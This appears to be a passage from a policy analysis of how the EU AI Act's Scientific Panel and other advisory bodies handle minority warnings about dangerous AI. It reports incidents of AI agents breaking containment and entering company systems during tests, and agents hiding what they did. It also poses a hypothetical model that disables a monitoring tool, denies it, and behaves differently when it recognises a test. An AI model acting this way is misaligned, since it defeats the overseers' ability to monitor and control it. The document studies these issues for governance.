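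*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets the Commission choose the panel's members after a public call for applicants. Each EU country should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and members must be independent of AI companies. These conditions spread the seats across countries and fields but don't require a range of opinions about danger. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them.

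Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. It can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. It can also remove members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations" (European Commission, 2025), which is a vaguer ground. The phrase probably refers to people who stop doing the work, but a persistent objector might worry about who decides what counts as effective.

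The AI Office provides the panel's secretariat together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Office also receives the panel's advice and decides whether to act on its alerts. Members can adopt only rules of procedure that the secretariat has proposed and accepts. Even if all 60 members wanted a right to publish dissents, they could not write one into the rules without the consent of Commission staff.

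The regulation does not mention minority opinions. It leaves voting to the rules of procedure, which the secretariat must publish. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, did not include any such rules, though the panel may have adopted some that appear elsewhere. It is unclear whether a dissenting member can insist that the panel publish her reasons.

A related council gives some idea of what the rules might contain. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), whose members represent EU governments, adopted rules that call for consensus where possible and a simple majority otherwise. Any member can insist on a formal vote, and members can make statements before a vote. The AI Office must draft "meaningful and complete" minutes and publish them, apart from confidential passages. The rules do not appear to include a right to a minority opinion.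 Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, but the main change he describes is an elected chair.

Under the Board's 2024 rules, a member who misses the deadline in a written vote counts as agreeing. The regulation allows the Scientific Panel to adopt a similar "silence procedure". This could matter a great deal to a minority, because an alert needs a majority of all 60 members, so not voting normally has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members did not reply, the alert would need the votes of 31 of the other 40, or only 11 if silence counted as agreement. The panel could instead decide that alerts always require an active vote.

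### What six members could do

Suppose six of the 60 members think a model is far more dangerous than their colleagues do. The regulation lets them take some steps immediately, but they need to find allies before they can take others.

| Step | Members needed | Allies the six must find | Who can still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start preparing an alert | No number set | None | Nobody, under the regulation |
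| Ask for a hearing | 3 | None | The chair |
| Ask for company information | 20 | 14 | The AI Office |
| Issue an alert | 31 | 25 | The AI Office can close it |
| Change the rules of procedure | 31 | 25 | The secretariat |

A hearing is the easiest way for the six to make their concern public. Any three members can ask the chair to arrange one with outside experts, companies or campaigners. The chair may refuse, but if the hearing takes place, the secretariat must publish its participants and conclusions. The regulation doesn't specify who writes the conclusions, so they may not reflect the six members' concern.

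Getting information from a company is harder. Only a rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, can ask for it, and the six can't appoint one themselves. One article of the regulation says the Commission makes the appointment and another says the secretariat does, but Commission staff have the main say in both cases. Twenty members must authorise the request, which must also show that the rapporteur needs the information to complete the task. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request and give reasons if it refuses.

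The six could draft an alert on their own initiative, but they would be unpaid, because the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. They would then need 25 of the other 54 members to vote for the alert. The AI Office would again have two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, but here the regulation does not require it to give reasons. The AI Office therefore has a weaker duty to respond to a formal warning from most of the panel than to a request supported by a third of it.

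A third of the council is much easier to reach than a majority. If each of the other 54 members independently had a 30% chance of siding with the six, the six would have about a 79% chance of finding at least the 14 allies needed for a third, but under a 1% chance of finding the 25 needed for a majority. Real members influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a minority with moderate support could often get a request through and would rarely get an alert.

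The Commission justifies the majority rule by the effect an alert could have on a company. That is a fair reason to require strong support before anyone restricts a model, but a less convincing one before anyone examines it, because an evaluation is a small burden compared with the damage a dangerous model could do. The regulation partly reflects this by setting a lower threshold for information, but that threshold is still far more than six people.

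If they failed, the six could speak publicly as individuals. Unlike the British code for scientific advisers, the regulation has no rule that members should support the panel's position once it is settled. They would have to leave out anything confidential they had learned through the panel, and the Commission could dismiss them if they disclosed it.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission took almost a year to form the panel. It opened applications on 16 June 2025, closed them that September, and announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That summer, the members had a real problem to consider when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google later admitted one of its Gemini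 models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The agenda covered loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models properly, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In 2019 an EU expert group had moved self-improving AI into a footnote.

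The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

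This is real influence, but it isn't a test of what a minority can do, because the AI Office was using its own powers and also wanted the information. It had already written to several AI companies in late August, before the special meeting. Nothing in the Commission's account suggests that 20 members had to authorise the questions despite resistance from officials.

Members met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions and invited them to propose topics for future work, which gives a worried member an early chance to put a danger on the agenda. They also discussed the scope of their initial work in areas including loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

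The European Commission mentions no alert in its account of that meeting. The panel may still have issued one, because the regulation requires publication of the panel's "opinions or recommendations" and does not specify whether an alert counts as either. But the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects in late November, so it had probably not yet voted on a disputed warning. It is too early to tell whether the panel will challenge the Commission or mostly approve its plans.

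### The Commission's other advisers

In an interview on the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen called the safety of very capable models a hot topic and said, "we in Europe are well equipped for that". The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she based this claim on the AI Act, which covers a model's whole life cycle. She also said regulators would use the Scientific Panel's guidance.

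On 16 November the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its advisory group on the ethics of science and technology took a more worried view in a joint statement. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while lower-risk uses could advance faster. They also want Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them.

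The statement is partly consistent with the interview. The advisers praise the ambition of EU law and warn against weakening it, and Virkkunen was mainly talking about the law. But a government can have good rules and too few people, computers and tests to enforce them. If Europe still has to build an independent capacity to evaluate models, "well equipped" was too strong.

The legal position was also less certain than she implied. Soares found legal experts who questioned how far the EU's powers extend, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. Virkkunen did acknowledge the danger. In November she warned that incidents like the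 Hugging Face break-in were likely to recur, and said the EU was raising the issue with other governments.

The statement is evidence that standing councils can publicly go further than the commissioner. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) notes that the Commission's own news page called a joint statement by the two groups an unusual step. However, because the two groups issued it together, it was not a minority warning. They were also not alone in their position by then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. The summary of the statement also gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, so members who disagreed about that could all have supported it.

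### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more formal independence than the EU panel but no power over companies. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They write reports and shorter briefs to inform governments but do not recommend specific policies, and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. UN staff help with logistics and other work the panel requests, but they do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

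The panel's first brief, released on 21 September 2026, covers the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the findings. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from three conditions: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three were now present in a real system.

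The summary offers two interpretations of what went wrong. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity while AI capabilities grew faster than safeguards. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better isolation of test systems might be enough if the first interpretation were the whole explanation, but if the second is also true, a more capable agent might understand the new safeguards and plan around them.

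In the UN summary, members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think AI would stay controllable, so they gave governments no reason to ignore the danger. They were more careful than the American committee, which in its 2023 statement only warned against letting existential risk distract from other concerns.

The September announcement doesn't show whether the panel was divided. It doesn't mention a vote, a dissenting member or how many of the 40 experts took the second interpretation seriously. They might really have agreed after such a striking incident, or some might have accepted cautious wording to get the brief out before world leaders met that week.

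The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is a review of research for governments, not a council that votes on advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a large group of contributors, an expert advisory panel and a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute. Earlier editions described disagreement in the main text. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention. This is much more informative than saying that experts differ, but it doesn't show how many contributors held each view or who they were, so readers can't ask them for their reasons.

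Bengio is a member of the EU panel, co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the international report, so a minister should not count the same warning from all three as three independent confirmations. The overlap could still help a minority, since someone who loses an argument on one body may be able to raise it on another.

### Washington, London and Tokyo

The United States, Britain and Japan have no obvious equivalent of the EU's Scientific Panel, which lets set numbers of its members demand information or issue a formal alert about a model.

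The National AI Advisory Committee discussed existential risk in 2023, but its page on the US government's website is now an archive. President Trump re-established a broader council, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in January 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balance and openness give a dissenter on an American council some chance of a public hearing, but the Act gives no right to attach a minority opinion. Politics may be a larger obstacle than the law. Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk, so an adviser who warned him about loss of control would be contradicting the person who appointed her.

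Britain disbanded its AI Council in 2023. Much of the government's expertise on dangerous AI is now in the AI Security Institute, a part of the science ministry that tests models. Its researchers can probably see far more evidence than part-time advisers, but they are government employees. The code of practice under which committees should record minority positions was written for outside advisers, so it may not much help an institute researcher whose managers reject her estimate.

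Japan set up an AI Strategy Council of outside experts in 2023. Its 2025 AI law then gave the leading role to a headquarters of the prime minister and other ministers, which makes decisions rather than giving advice. Under Japan's general guidelines, councils should be balanced, but as the 2004 debate about the Japan Trench showed, members can speak freely in a meeting and still have their views left out of the summary.

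### Two hypothetical warnings

The two cases below are invented, and their outcomes are inferences from the rules. In each, six members of the EU panel give a warning that the other 54 at first reject.

The first warning is about loss of control. In a safety test, a new model switches off a monitoring tool and then denies it. The six think the model would do the same in ordinary use. The others think it recognised that the test was artificial and acted out the story it had been given.

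Both sides have read the same transcript but disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose everyone starts with a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous tendency to deceive. The six think the behaviour is ten times as likely from a model with that tendency as from one without it, so they raise their estimate to about 34%. The others think it is only one and a half times as likely, so they raise theirs to about 7%. Repeating the test won't settle the disagreement, because the model might act out the same story again.

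Records of how the model behaved during training and ordinary use would help more, but the company has them. The six need 14 colleagues to authorise a request for them, and the records may be what would persuade those colleagues. If the AI Office agrees to the request, only the rapporteur and two contributors can see the answer. The other 57 members would then have to vote on an alert without reading the main evidence, and the Commission would have chosen the three who had.

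The law also requires an alert to show a concrete, identifiable risk, which makes it harder to warn about future models. If the six say that this model is dangerous, they can try to show such a risk. If they think it is harmless but that its successor will be much harder to control, they have no particular model to report. They could still ask for a hearing or try to persuade the panel to write an opinion. Secrecy would only partly restrict them, since they could describe the general mechanism and the published test to anyone.

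The second warning is about misuse. Six members with expertise in biology find that a model correctly explains a laboratory step that has prevented amateurs from making a dangerous virus. This evidence is easier to check, because another specialist can judge whether the answer is correct, and a trial with a harmless substitute can show whether the model helps beginners succeed.

Members might still disagree after a trial. Suppose that 12 of 40 people complete the harmless task with the model's help, compared with 6 of 40 without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A larger trial could reduce the doubt, and members could agree beforehand on what result would change their minds. Such an agreement is harder to reach when the model may detect that people are testing it.

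The main obstacle to the second warning is that the six can't show their evidence to outsiders. Publishing the model's answer could help someone make the virus. The regulation allows the secretariat to withhold an opinion that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". Members must also protect classified and sensitive information. If the majority rejected the alert, or the AI Office closed it, journalists and other scientists would have nothing to examine, so a wrong decision would be much harder to notice than in the first case.

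The panel could publish the trial's numbers and each side's estimate without naming the virus or the step, much as a council can put an attack method in a confidential annex. Readers would know there was a disagreement and how serious it was, but they would have to trust the specialists about the step.

Different rules would help the two warnings to different degrees.

| Change | Loss-of-control warning | Misuse warning |
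|---|---|---|
| A council of 12 instead of 60 | Probably one or two supporters, or none | Possibly nobody who can check the biology |
| Staff who don't work for the AI Office | More control over the draft | Perhaps less access to secret evidence |
| A right to publish a minority opinion | Outsiders could test the whole argument | Outsiders would see the estimate but not the proof |
| A duty to explain why an alert was closed | A public answer about what the test proves | An answer that may have to stay confidential |

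Council size matters because it takes three members to request a hearing. If 10% of experts share the minority's view and the Commission picks members at random, a panel of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least three of them, compared with about 11% for a council of 12. Even a large general panel can lack the right specialists for a warning about misuse. The US biosecurity board was designed to include them, but most of its seats are empty.

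An independent secretariat would also have drawbacks. On the UN panel, staff could not easily rewrite the six members' argument, because they do not direct the scientific work. But the panel can't make a company hand over its records. The AI Office can, so it could do more to help the six members, and also more to obstruct them. For a warning about misuse, where the decisive evidence may be secret, the members would probably give up some control over the draft in return for access to those records.

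The right to publish would help the first warning most. If the EU panel had the food safety authority's rule, the six could publish their reasoning about the test beside the majority's reply, and researchers elsewhere could design a better test. The same right would do little more for the second warning than make a number public. The six biologists would need someone they trust to see the evidence. The Commission could arrange this by letting any six members name one of the two contributors who read a company's answer.
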